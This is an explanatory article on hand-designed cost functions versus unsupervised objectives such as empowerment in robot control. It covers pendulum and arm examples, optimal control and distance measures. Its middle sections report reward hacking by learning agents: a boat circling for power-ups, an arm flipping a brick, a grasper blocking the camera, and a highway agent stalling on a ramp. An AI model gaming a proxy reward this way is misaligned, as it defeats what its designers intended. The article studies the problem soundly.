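# Hand-designed cost functions and unsupervised objectives in robot control

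## What does a cost function do, and what would replace it?

A cost function assigns a number to every action a machine can take in every situation, with higher numbers being worse. The controller picks actions that keep the running total small. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, the notes for an MIT course, attributes this approach's success in robotics to its generality, because an engineer can pose almost any task this way and work on it with similar tools. But a person has to write the function, usually a new one for each task, and a robot that scores well on it may still not do what that person intended.

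An alternative to describing tasks is to compute the objective from the robot's own physics, for example by having the robot seek states where its actions make the most difference. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017), from a Volkswagen research lab in Munich, argues for this approach. The paper makes several criticisms of hand-written cost functions and proposes a remedy that may or may not address them.

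### A pendulum with a weak motor

A rigid rod hangs from a pivot, and a motor can turn it. The task is to swing the rod upright and balance it. The Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* is a standard version of this task and belongs to a widely used collection of test problems for learning algorithms.

Two numbers describe the rod at any moment: its angle θ, measured in radians from upright, and its angular velocity ω. Together they are the *state*. The *action* is the motor's torque u. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action. Karl and colleagues used the standard pendulum with a little friction added, and with their values for length, mass and gravity (1, 1 and 10) the rule for each step of 0.05 seconds is:

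new ω = ω + 0.05 × (15 sin θ + 3u − 0.15ω)

new θ = θ + 0.05 × new ω

The term 15 sin θ represents gravity. It is zero when the rod points straight up or straight down and reaches 15 when the rod is horizontal. The motor can produce at most 2 newton-metres in either direction, so its term, 3u, never exceeds 6. The motor can therefore hold the rod at most about 24 degrees from the bottom, the angle whose sine is 6/15. To raise the rod higher, the motor has to swing it back and forth. Ignoring friction, one full push from rest carries the rod to about 49 degrees from the bottom, a full push the other way carries it to about 122 degrees on the far side, and a third takes it over the top.

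A *policy* is the rule by which the controller chooses an action in each state, and for a pendulum an engineer can write a good one directly. Tedrake derives one from energy. The motor adds energy at the rate u × ω, so pushing in the direction of motion always adds some. The policy compares the rod's energy with its energy when upright, then pushes with the motion if there is too little and against it if there is too much. This works and tolerates errors in the estimated mass, but it fails to start from a dead hang, where ω is zero. It also does not hold the rod at the top, so the engineer has to switch to a different controller near there, at a threshold Tedrake calls "somewhat arbitrary". Similar energy rules exist for a few related machines, but they took some cleverness to find, and Tedrake suspects they will not scale to complicated machines.

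A cost function spares the designer that work. According to a robotics text from the University of Illinois, the designer can think at a higher level, about what the robot should do, while an algorithm works out how to do it.

### What the weights trade

The Farama Foundation scores its pendulum at every step with the cost

c = θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²

or rather with its negative, since people who work on reinforcement learning prefer to maximise a *reward*. The cost is zero only when the rod is upright and still with the motor off. The worst possible score is about 16.3, for a rod passing the bottom at the speed limit of 8 radians per second with the motor at full torque.

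The weights set how the cost function trades off angle, velocity and torque. Only their ratios matter, since doubling all three leaves the best behaviour unchanged. With a weight of 0.1 on squared velocity, turning at 1 radian per second adds as much to the cost as standing 18 degrees off upright. Raising that weight favours a gentler but slower arrival at the top. If it is raised far enough, hanging still becomes the rod's lowest-cost behaviour over a limited stretch of time. The weight on torque is so small that full power adds only as much to the cost as a lean of less than four degrees, so a designer who cared about the battery would want a larger weight there.

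The formula penalises speed everywhere, but the rod cannot reach the top without speed. A full-power swing-up passes through the bottom at close to 8 radians per second, where its score is close to the worst possible. The formula is therefore sensible only for a controller that adds up costs over time.

Different cost functions can describe the same task but produce different motion. In Tedrake's simplest example, a limited force must bring a brick on a frictionless surface to rest at a mark. If the cost is elapsed time, the best policy pushes and then brakes with maximum force, and the brick arrives in finite time. If the cost is a weighted sum of squared position and velocity, the brick approaches the mark exponentially. Tedrake notes that without a limit on the force, the best policy under either cost would use infinite force, which is one reason designers add a penalty on effort.

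### From a cost to behaviour

Suppose the pendulum's controller looked only one step ahead. With the pendulum hanging straight down, it would push to one side, because that reduces θ² a little. The pendulum would end up about 24 degrees from the bottom and stay there, with a cost of about 7.5 per step, compared with 9.9 when hanging straight down. Swinging back through the bottom would raise the cost immediately and reduce it only later.

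The remedy is to score a state by everything that follows from it. The *value function* V gives the total future cost from a state if the controller acts well from there on, and it satisfies a recursion:

V(state) = the minimum over u of [ c(state, u) + V(next state) ]

The *horizon*, which may be finite or infinite, is the number of steps over which the controller counts costs. With an infinite horizon, the total must stay finite, as it can for the pendulum because a balanced rod adds nothing to it. When the total would otherwise be infinite, engineers often discount later costs, multiplying them by a factor slightly below one for each step into the future. Tedrake warns that discounting changes which policy is best, and that the best policy under a discounted cost can even be unstable.

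*Optimal control* means finding the policy with the lowest long-run cost. For the pendulum, a computer can do this almost by brute force. It lays a grid over angle and velocity, guesses V at each grid point, and applies the recursion repeatedly until the values converge. The policy is then the torque that achieves the minimum in each state. The pendulum's grid has two dimensions, but Tedrake says the method scales badly beyond four or five, and a walking robot's state has many more.

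*Model predictive control*, or MPC, avoids computing V everywhere. The controller measures the present state, plans a short sequence of actions that minimises the cost over the next N steps, carries out the first action, then measures and plans again. Johansson (2024), in *Linear quadratic and model predictive control*, traces it to chemical plants in the 1970s and describes the cost function as the part of the method that makes the trade-offs explicit. Each half-swing of the pendulum lasts sixteen steps or more, so a ten-step plan ends before a backswing can lower the total cost, and the controller produces the same useless lean. The usual remedy is to add a *terminal cost*, which depends on the state in which the plan ends and accounts for the costs that would come after. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines MPC by its combination of a short moving horizon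 and an approximate terminal cost. If the terminal cost were the true value function, even a one-step plan would be optimal.

Tedrake calls *reinforcement learning* "the machine learning name for optimal control", but in practice the name usually implies learning from trials. In the Farama version of the pendulum, each trial starts at a random angle and lasts 200 steps, and after every step the program receives the new state and a reward. It adjusts its policy to increase the total reward, without needing to know the equation of motion. It often uses a learned estimate of the value function, which *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes as the expected discounted cost of following a given policy. The program learns about the task only through the reward, so the form of the reward affects learning as well as the final behaviour. CSuite, another set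 of test problems, has a similar pendulum whose default reward is 1 near upright and 0 everywhere else, so the program gets no sign that it is improving until it first reaches the top by luck.

These methods all take the cost function as given. A better solver finds a lower total cost, but whether that means a better swing-up depends on how well the person who wrote the function captured what a good swing-up is.

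### The case for leaving the task out

Karl and colleagues start with how much work it takes to design a cost function. They say it is hard to find a cost that makes a robot walk, so designers reward a consequence of walking, such as moving fast, then repeatedly watch what the robot does and adjust the cost. For the two-legged walker in a standard benchmark, designers rewarded forward movement, then added penalties for tilting the head, falling and using too much torque. Even a cost that seems obvious needs such adjustments. A stock-trading program should maximise profit, but its designers generally also want it to avoid large risks, so they have to add a term for that.

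They give two reasons for the difficulty. First, many tasks are ill-posed, meaning that many different behaviours minimise the stated cost but only some are what the user wanted. Second, some natural costs ignore the dynamics. Their example is the straight-line distance between a robot arm's current state and its goal, which ignores how the arm can move.

Their alternative is a control method in which "each state's value is based solely on the system dynamics". They use empowerment, which measures how much influence the machine's actions have on the state that follows. Empowerment is low in states where actions change nothing. For a pendulum, they say, it is high when the rod stands upright, and for a two-legged robot it is highest when the robot is standing. If that is right, a controller can learn to balance without anyone specifying balance as the goal.

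Even if the complaints about hand-designed costs are all correct, unsupervised objectives may be the wrong remedy. An objective that leaves out the task can't describe it wrongly, but it also contains no information about what the designer wants. In the pendulum example, the motor has most influence when the rod is upright, which happens to be where the designer wanted it. Someone who wanted the same rod to hang still, or to spin at a steady speed, would compute the same objective and get the same upright rod. The proposal therefore needs evidence both that dynamics-based objectives avoid the faults of written costs and that they produce behaviour people want in cases less favourable than the pendulum.

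The paper gives some reason for caution about the word "solely". In training, Karl and colleagues add a term that keeps the policy close to a fixed random one, and they choose its weight relative to empowerment by hand, with different values for different machines. For future work, they also propose combining empowerment with task rewards "such as distance to a goal". Such rewards resemble the costs they had just criticised, and the proposal suggests that they did not expect empowerment alone to be enough for every purpose.

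### What "unsupervised" covers

The word "unsupervised" causes confusion because it can describe either the objective or how a machine learns its model of the world. People also sometimes apply it too loosely, to any objective that nobody wrote down as a formula.

Empowerment is an objective with no task in it. Nobody tells the machine, in any form, what the pendulum is for.

An objective learned from people does specify a task. Someone watches pairs of swing-ups and says which is better, or demonstrates one by hand, and a program fits a reward function to these judgments or demonstrations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats rewards learned from human preferences as an extension of the ordinary framework, which is fair because the fitted reward replaces the hand-written one. The fitted reward may still not match what the person wanted if there were too few comparisons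 or the person judged them badly.

Learning a model is separate from choosing an objective, because a model predicts what will happen but doesn't specify what should happen. A program can learn a model without labels by recording torques and sensor readings and fitting a network to predict the next readings. Karl and colleagues also do this for a ball in a box and for the two-legged walker, where they assume no prior knowledge of the dynamics. For the pendulum they used the known equation, but the objective was still unsupervised. An engineer could also do the reverse, learning the pendulum's dynamics from raw recordings and then planning with the quadratic cost above. The model would then be unsupervised, but the objective would still be hand-written.

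## Why can a robot minimise its cost and still do the wrong thing?

A controller can reach the lowest possible cost and still not do what its designer wanted. Sometimes the task is ill-posed, meaning that unintended behaviours reach the same lowest cost as the intended one. The designer can fix this by adding a preference among those behaviours. In other cases, the cost function uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants, and the behaviour that scores best on it is a bad one. The designer then has to change the cost function so that a different behaviour scores best.

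### An arm with a joint to spare

Take a robot arm that moves in a plane and has three links, each 1 metre long. Its cost is the squared distance between its tip and a target at (2, 0), two metres straight out from the base. If φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the links' angles from the horizontal, the tip is at

x = cos φ₁ + cos φ₂ + cos φ₃

y = sin φ₁ + sin φ₂ + sin φ₃

Because the cosine of 60° is ½, one link at 0°, one at 60° and one at −60° give x = 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, while the sines cancel. The order of the links doesn't change the sums, so the postures (0°, 60°, −60°), (60°, 0°, −60°) and (60°, −60°, 0°) all put the tip on the target at zero cost. Infinitely many other postures do too, because the target fixes two coordinates and the arm has three angles. The first link can point anywhere within about 75° of the horizontal and the other two can still reach the target. Karl and colleagues attribute unwanted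 behaviour of this kind to unconstrained degrees of freedom, of which this arm has one.

The arm's owner might care which posture the arm takes. For example, an obstacle at (1, 0) would block both (0°, 60°, −60°) and (60°, −60°, 0°), because each puts a joint there.

The usual remedy is to add a term to the cost. One option is the sum of the squared joint angles, which favours postures with little bending. If the arm works in a vertical plane, another option is the sum of the squared torques that the motors need to hold the arm up. A designer who wants the first link to stay level can add the squared shoulder angle. The table gives all three terms, assuming uniform 1-kilogram links and gravity of 10 m/s².

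| Posture | Bending (degrees²) | Holding torque (N·m)² | Shoulder angle (degrees²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0°, 60°, −60°) | 18,000 | 1,331 | 0 |
| (60°, 0°, −60°) | 10,800 | 1,213 | 3,600 |
| (60°, −60°, 0°) | 21,600 | 806 | 3,600 |

Each term selects a different one of the three postures, and the posture that needs the least torque bends the joints most. All three terms are reasonable, but the original cost didn't imply any of them, so the designer has to choose both a term and its weight. Any positive weight on bending leaves the tip slightly off the target, because squared distance grows very slowly near zero and straightening the arm a little reduces the bending term by more than it increases the distance term.

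A reward for walking leaves much more of the behaviour unspecified. The two-legged walker mentioned earlier is the Farama Foundation's BipedalWalker, a simulated robot with a motor at each hip and knee that has to cross slightly uneven ground. It earns about 300 points for reaching the far end. If only forward motion counted, the robot could hop, drag a leg or throw itself forwards. The 100-point penalty for a fall discourages it from throwing itself forwards, and the smaller penalty for torque discourages thrashing. But no term measures the order in which the legs move, so a limp and an even stride score differently only if they differ in distance covered, head tilt, torque or falls.

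The benchmark comes with this formula. Roy (2024) points out in a doctoral thesis from Polytechnique Montréal, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that most research relies on such predefined rewards, so many researchers never have to write one. Roy argues that in real applications, the choice of reward can decide whether a project succeeds.

### Working backwards from behaviour

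A designer who can't describe the right posture could demonstrate it and let a program work out the reward. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and its difficulty is that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and identified the size of that set as a key difficulty. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal for it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes.

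Suppose someone watches the arm choose (60°, −60°, 0°) from the three postures above. Its designer may have wanted low torque. But the last link is also level in that posture, so perhaps the designer wanted the arm to carry a cup without spilling. More recordings of the same movement wouldn't show which aim the designer had. Recordings with the target elsewhere might, because the two aims can require different postures there.

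From all the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell chose one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This rules out the zero reward and turns the search into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But maximising the margin is a convenient rule for breaking ties, much like the bending term for the arm, and the demonstrator may have had some other reward in mind.

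### When the proxy goes up and the real value goes down

In a boat-racing game, a learning program drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for this sort of thing, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it its first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the total it can expect under the proxy. The two functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

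J₂(π′) > J₂(π) and J₁(π′) < J₁(π)

Switching from a policy π to another policy π′ can increase the proxy reward while reducing the true reward. If no pair of policies has this property, the two reward functions are *unhackable*, and improving the proxy never reduces the true reward. The definition covers all pairs of policies, not just the best policy, because learning programs often stop before reaching the best policy and nobody can predict which ones they will pass through on the way.

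Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this omission is harmless, because a dirty kitchen can cancel the owner's gain from one extra clean room but can't outweigh it. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although this leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two. Errors in the weights can also be harmless or harmful. A proxy that values all rooms equally is safe if the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy still favours cleaning the attic and bedroom over cleaning the kitchen, although the owner values the kitchen more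 than the other two rooms together.

The harmless omission stops being harmless if the robot may act at random. Take the proxy that leaves out the kitchen, and compare two policies:

- π always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten. Its proxy score is 0.9 and its true value is 1.9.
- π′ always cleans the attic and nothing else. Its proxy score is 1 and its true value is 1.

Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true value by 0.9.

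Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may randomise), switching to a policy that scores higher on a proxy reward can lower the true reward, with two exceptions. The pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score.

The reason is that expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and action. A policy's total is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted. A policy that randomises can adjust these visit counts slightly in every direction the dynamics allow. Unless both rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. In the house, such an adjustment makes the attic slightly more likely and the kitchen much less likely.

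Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in that proof and closed it by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not provide the same guarantee, because these sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

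The theorem establishes that a harmful switch between policies exists, but not that a learning program will make it or that the loss will be large. In a version of the pendulum with finitely many states and torques, doubling the weight on torque from 0.001 to 0.002 would create a hackable pair, but few engineers would worry about that. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition of reward hacking is arguably too strict, because it counts a case against the proxy even when no learner would ever find the policy with the better true value. They remark that a robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement clearly too restrictive and argues that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from functions unrelated to the true reward. Many people use the term more loosely. *Reward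 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey covering language models and similar systems, uses it to mean that optimisation systematically raises the proxy while degrading the true objective.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis from rewards to dynamics. The reward function is correct, but the robot plans with an inaccurate model of the world, so the policy that looks better in the model can be worse in reality. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies, and that limiting the robot to a finite set no longer guarantees they can be avoided. This gives some reason to doubt that an objective computed from learned dynamics would escape the proxy problem. However, the theorem doesn't cover that case directly, because it holds the reward function fixed, and an objective like empowerment changes whenever the model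 does.

### Bricks, cartwheels and merging cars

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm with six joints and three fingers to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The basic reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise, gave the learner very little guidance, so they also designed intermediate rewards. One of these depended on the height of the brick's underside, and the arm learned to turn the brick upside down.

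A brick's underside is about one brick's height above the table whether the brick is lying upside down or stacked properly on another. If the robot is rewarded for that height, flipping the brick earns about as much as stacking it, and flipping is much easier to discover. This is as much an ill-posed task as a bad proxy, which is how the case is usually described, and the two problems often overlap in practice. Popov and colleagues eventually trained arms to stack reliably in fewer than 10 million simulated steps.

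Skalse and colleagues mention two other cases from the same period. In one, a robot meant to grasp an object earned the reward by placing itself between the object and the camera. In the other, a better-optimised controller for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, found a cartwheel that beat all previous scores by so much that it broke the simulator. The cartwheel suggests that a reward can look sound for years because no learner has been good enough to exploit it.

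Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested that idea. They wrote nine faulty proxies across four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They made agents more capable mainly by enlarging the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the setting. They also tried longer training, finer control over actions and more accurate observations.

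In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew. Sorting the results by the type of fault gives the following picture:

| Fault in the proxy | Example | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | Average speed instead of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 | 1 |

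The pattern is only suggestive with so few cases, but it fits the cleaning robot, where moderate errors in the weights did no harm. In Riverraid, one of the three cases of wrong weights counted as harmless, larger networks didn't exploit the proxy, but longer training on it eventually reduced the true reward.

The clearest failure involved a highway where cars join from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes and used average speed as the proxy. Small networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to brake. Average speed rose, but so did average commute time, because the people on the ramp were stuck there.

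In four of the five failures, the behaviour changed abruptly at some network size, so observing smaller networks would have given little warning. The proxies were also not obviously bad, since most were positively correlated with the true reward. The only exception that Pan and colleagues found was average speed on the merging highway.

The researchers built these proxies to be faulty, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often real reward functions fail. Some of the "true" rewards are also open to dispute. In the insulin case, the proxy was a medical measure of risk and the true reward was the expected expense to a patient with little money. The larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and some patients would call that an improvement. The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that a proxy which works with a weak optimiser may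 fail with a stronger one.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) still starts from the premise that hand-designed rewards often produce unintended policies. It covers highway driving, insulin doses and pandemic rules.

### Tasks that no reward can express

An extra term was enough to separate the arm's postures, but for some tasks no such term exists, at least if the reward is *Markov*. A Markov reward depends only on the present step. The pendulum's cost is of this kind, as are most rewards in reinforcement learning. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) treats a task as a set of acceptable policies and proves that, for some tasks, no Markov reward makes all of those policies optimal and every other policy worse. One example is a task in which a robot on a grid may move in any direction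 but must always move in the same one.

A smaller example of theirs shows why, and it is easy to put in terms of a robot. Suppose a robot alternates between two workstations whatever it does, and at each one it can use its left or its right hand. The designer will accept left at station 1 and right at station 2, or the reverse, but not the same hand at both. A policy's total reward is the part it earns at station 1 plus the part it earns at station 2. Call these parts L₁ or R₁ and L₂ or R₂, according to the hand used. If both acceptable policies are optimal, with a total of M, then

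L₁ + R₂ = M and R₁ + L₂ = M

Adding the two equations and regrouping gives

(L₁ + L₂) + (R₁ + R₂) = 2M

The bracketed expressions are the totals for the two unacceptable policies. Neither can exceed M, the best possible total, so both must equal M. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks at a time in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting included some tasks that no reward could express. The share of tasks that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

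This limit will make no difference to many designers. If one acceptable behaviour is enough, they can reward only that one, for instance using the left hand at station 1 and the right hand at station 2. The limit matters when the designer wants to leave the choice open, but even then, giving the robot a memory often solves the problem. If the state includes the hand the robot used last, a reward of 1 for switching hands expresses the task.

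Bowling, Martin and colleagues showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that a Markov reward can capture preferences exactly when they satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and one further axiom about time. Roughly, the further axiom requires that adding the same step before two possible futures never reverses the preference between them. The workstation task violates it because the better hand at station 2 depends on what happened at station 1. Risk aversion can violate it too. Suppose a robot gains 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between gaining 0 and gaining 1. If its designer cares enough about a steady total, the robot should choose the opposite of its first gain, which requires remembering what that gain was.

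Some goals can't be expressed by any reward function, even one with memory, because they break a standard axiom called independence. This axiom requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on expected outcomes, such as damage, can break it. For example, a designer may want a robot to work as fast as possible while keeping its expected damage below a limit. Mixing in a very safe option can bring a reckless one within the limit and so reverse the preference.

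A designer also needs to know where the robot will work. Abel and colleagues proved that even when a task can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them.

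## Why does distance to the goal mislead a controller?

Many robot tasks consist of reaching a particular state, and the obvious cost for them is the remaining distance to that state. Karl and colleagues objected that this cost ignores the dynamics. Even a single mass on a line shows why that matters.

### A mass on a line

A mass of 1 kilogram slides without friction along a line. A motor can accelerate it at up to 1 m/s² in either direction, and it must come to rest at the origin as soon as possible. This is the brick from Tedrake's example, with numbers added. The state is the position x and the velocity v. Compare two starting states:

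- State A is 1 metre from the origin, moving towards it at √2 (about 1.41) metres per second.
- State B is 0.5 metres from the origin, moving away from it at 1 metre per second.

Treating x and v as coordinates on a plane gives a Euclidean distance to the goal of √(1 + 2) = 1.73 for A and √(0.25 + 1) = 1.12 for B, so B looks closer.

From A, the mass only has to brake. Losing √2 m/s at 1 m/s² takes √2 seconds (about 1.41), and at an average speed of √2/2 m/s the mass covers exactly 1 metre in that time, so it stops at the origin. No controller could stop it there sooner, because the velocity can't change by more than 1 m/s each second.

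From B, the mass is going the wrong way:

1. It brakes for 1 second, drifting another 0.5 metres, and stops at x = 1.
2. It accelerates back for 1 second, covering 0.5 metres and reaching 1 m/s.
3. It brakes for 1 second over the last 0.5 metres.

That takes 3 seconds, more than twice as long as from A. LaValle, Sakcak and LaValle (2022), in *Bang-Bang Boosting of RRTs*, derive why this plan is the fastest. The sign of a certain quantity determines which way the motor should push. That quantity changes along a straight line over time, so it crosses zero at most once. The best plan therefore pushes at full strength one way and then at full strength the other way, with at most one switch. (Steps 1 and 2 are a single push, since the force points the same way in both.)

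Reweighting the distance doesn't help. If squared velocity has weight w, the squared distance is 1 + 2w for A and 0.25 + w for B, so A's is larger for every positive w. Squaring the velocity discards its sign, which shows whether the mass is moving toward the goal or away from it.

Euclidean distance is also the same in both directions, but travel time isn't. Getting from A to rest at the origin takes 1.41 seconds. The reverse trip takes 4.24 seconds, because the mass has to go out to 2 metres, stop, and come back to pass the 1-metre mark at the right speed.

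Travel time can even jump when the goal moves slightly. A mass passing the origin at 1 m/s reaches a point just ahead, at the same velocity, almost immediately. To pass a point just behind it at that velocity, it has to stop, back up beyond the point and accelerate forward again, which takes 4 seconds. *Generalizing Informed Sampling for Asymptotically Optimal Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning* (2017) describes these discontinuities, which Euclidean path length doesn't have.

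### The pendulum and the maze

The same problem occurs with the pendulum. Suppose the rod is passing the bottom at 7.75 radians per second, just fast enough to reach the top if the motor only makes up for friction. It comes within 10 degrees of upright in about 0.8 seconds. Now suppose the motor is holding the rod still, 24 degrees from the bottom. From there, the rod needs at least 0.8 seconds to swing back through the bottom and up the other side before it can begin its final rise. Yet the Euclidean distance from upright is 8.4 in the first case and 2.7 in the second. The Farama Foundation's cost is also lower in the second.

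Walls cause a similar failure even without momentum. If a thin wall 8 metres long stands between a robot and its goal, and each is half a metre from the wall's midpoint, the straight-line distance is 1 metre but the shortest path is about 8 metres. Halfway along that path, at the end of the wall, the robot is about 4 metres from the goal, four times as far as when it started. A controller that reduces the straight-line distance at every step therefore stays pressed against the wall.

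Distance to the goal can mislead a car's controller even on open ground, because a car can't move sideways. *L4KDE* (2022) gives the example of a car for which a nearby position is hard to reach, and reports that in many common planning tasks, the nearest state by Euclidean distance is frequently hard to reach.

### The measure that would work

For the mass, the right measure of progress is the minimum time to the goal. The two-push argument gives a formula for it. If the mass needs to push towards negative x first, the time is

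T = v + 2√(x + v²/2)

and the opposite case is its mirror image. Putting in state B gives 1 + 2√1 = 3. State A lies exactly on the boundary between the two cases, and the formula gives −√2 + 2√2 = √2.

T, the minimum time needed to reach the goal, is the optimal value function for a cost of 1 per second, so a controller that has it only needs to look one step ahead. T keeps falling during any backswing or detour that is part of the fastest route, so the controller doesn't treat these movements as setbacks.

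But the value function is also the solution of the control problem, so anyone who could write it down would not need an optimiser. Even for the mass, which is about the simplest system with momentum, finding T required working out the best plan from every state. For the pendulum, the value function has to be computed numerically on a grid. For harder problems, LaValle and colleagues call the true optimal cost-to-go "presumably unattainable", so the practical methods all approximate it.

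### Solving a simpler system instead

When the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, an engineer can calculate the value function exactly, as long as there are no obstacles or limits on force. If the mass pays x² + v² + u² per second, the result is

V = √3x² + 2xv + √3v²

The middle term is negative when the mass is moving towards the origin and positive when it is moving away, so V depends on the direction of motion, unlike Euclidean distance. V is 2.37 for state A and 3.17 for state B, which is the correct order.

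This fails further from the goal. A mass 8 metres away and approaching at 4 m/s needs 4 seconds, while one at rest 5 metres away needs 4.47 seconds, yet V is higher for the first (74.6) than for the second (43.3). This is partly because V measures a different cost, but also because V assumes that the resting mass can start with an acceleration of 5 m/s², five times the limit. For the pendulum, the usual linear model is accurate enough near upright to be useful for balancing. From the bottom, however, the resulting controller would require more than 15 newton-metres from a 2 newton-metre motor, and it would never plan a backswing.

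*Kinodynamic RRT* (2012) uses linear models of this kind to plan whole trajectories. It computes the lowest cost between pairs of states, counting both time and effort but ignoring limits and obstacles. It then joins the collision-free pieces. The paper also notes that the infinite-horizon version of the linear method can bring a system like the mass to a chosen position or a chosen velocity, but not both if the velocity isn't zero, since a moving mass can't stay where it is.

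LaValle and colleagues use the minimum time as the distance. Their planner grows a tree of states that the robot can reach. It repeatedly picks a random state, finds the nearest state already in the tree, and steers from one towards the other. They measured "nearest" with the time formula, applied to many masses at once, and steered with the pushes that reach the target fastest. In simulated problems with up to 2,000 dimensions, this cut computing time by orders of magnitude compared with Euclidean distances and constant pushes. Because the comparison changes both the distance and the steering, it doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from the distance. The method also suits robots with a motor for every joint, because the planner can treat each joint as a separate mass.

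Other machines need their own approximations. For car-like robots, *Risk Bounded Nonlinear Robot Motion Planning With Integrated Perception & Control* (2022) combines the distance to the target with two angles, each weighted by a constant. This formula correctly gives different distances in the two directions, but someone has to choose the constants, which brings back some of the hand-tuning that a dynamics-based distance was meant to avoid.

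### Counting the steps

A robot without a usable model can measure distances by moving around and counting steps. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019) defines the *dynamical distance* between two states as the average number of steps the robot's current policy takes to get from the first to the second.

The training step is ordinary regression. The robot runs its policy and records the states it passes through. The program picks two moments from the same run, i and a later one j, and shows a neural network the two states. The network outputs an estimate d, and the program adjusts it to reduce

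½ (d(stateᵢ, stateⱼ) − (j − i))²

The program then improves the policy, using the estimated distance to the goal as the cost at each step, and repeats the process with the new policy.

Distance can mislead a controller because it counts steps only in runs that reached the goal. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in two steps by a risky route that usually leaves it stuck, or in three steps by a safe one. The risky route has a distance of 2 however rarely it succeeds, so a robot that moves to the state with the smallest distance will always take it. Hartikainen and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the distances over the whole run. If the robot gets stuck far from the goal, each further step adds a large distance to the sum, which makes the risky route unattractive. Minimising the sum also worked better in their simulations, where nothing was random, and they say they don't fully understand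 why.

They tested the method on a real robot hand with nine joints, which had to turn a valve by 180 degrees using only 32 by 32 pixel images. Every 10,000 steps, a person looked at the final states of several recent attempts and picked the one closest to what they wanted. The hand learned the task in eight hours from ten of these choices, all made in the first four hours. It did about as well as a standard learning program given a carefully shaped reward. In a simulated version, a program that was penalized 1 point for each step until it reached the goal learned the task when given precise measurements but failed when given images.

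On simulated running robots, the method beat an earlier preference-based one on all but one of the tasks, using 100 choices where the earlier one used 750. These results are less impressive than they look, because a program made the 100 choices. It always picked the state furthest in the desired direction, so the goal was in effect still a written rule about forward movement.

A distance learned this way also depends on the current policy, so a clumsy policy produces poor distances, and the robot must keep collecting new data as it improves. Hartikainen and colleagues list this as a main limitation. The network also provides little information about states the robot has never visited. When other researchers tested the method on a simulated kitchen, it succeeded at none of the tasks, which they attributed to poor exploration.

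### Distances inside a world model

Those researchers were Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*. Their robot learns a model of its dynamics, known as a *world model*, so it can practise in imagined runs and count steps there at no physical cost. It explores without a task, and afterwards a person gives it a picture of the desired state. They compared a step-counting distance with one based on how similar the model's internal descriptions of two states are:

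| Simulated task | Success with step counts (%) | Success with similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen objects | 37.5 | 6.0 |
| Blocks and bins | 69.4 | 45.8 |
| Four-legged poses | 31.4 | 56.1 |
| Two-legged poses | 36.7 | 73.1 |

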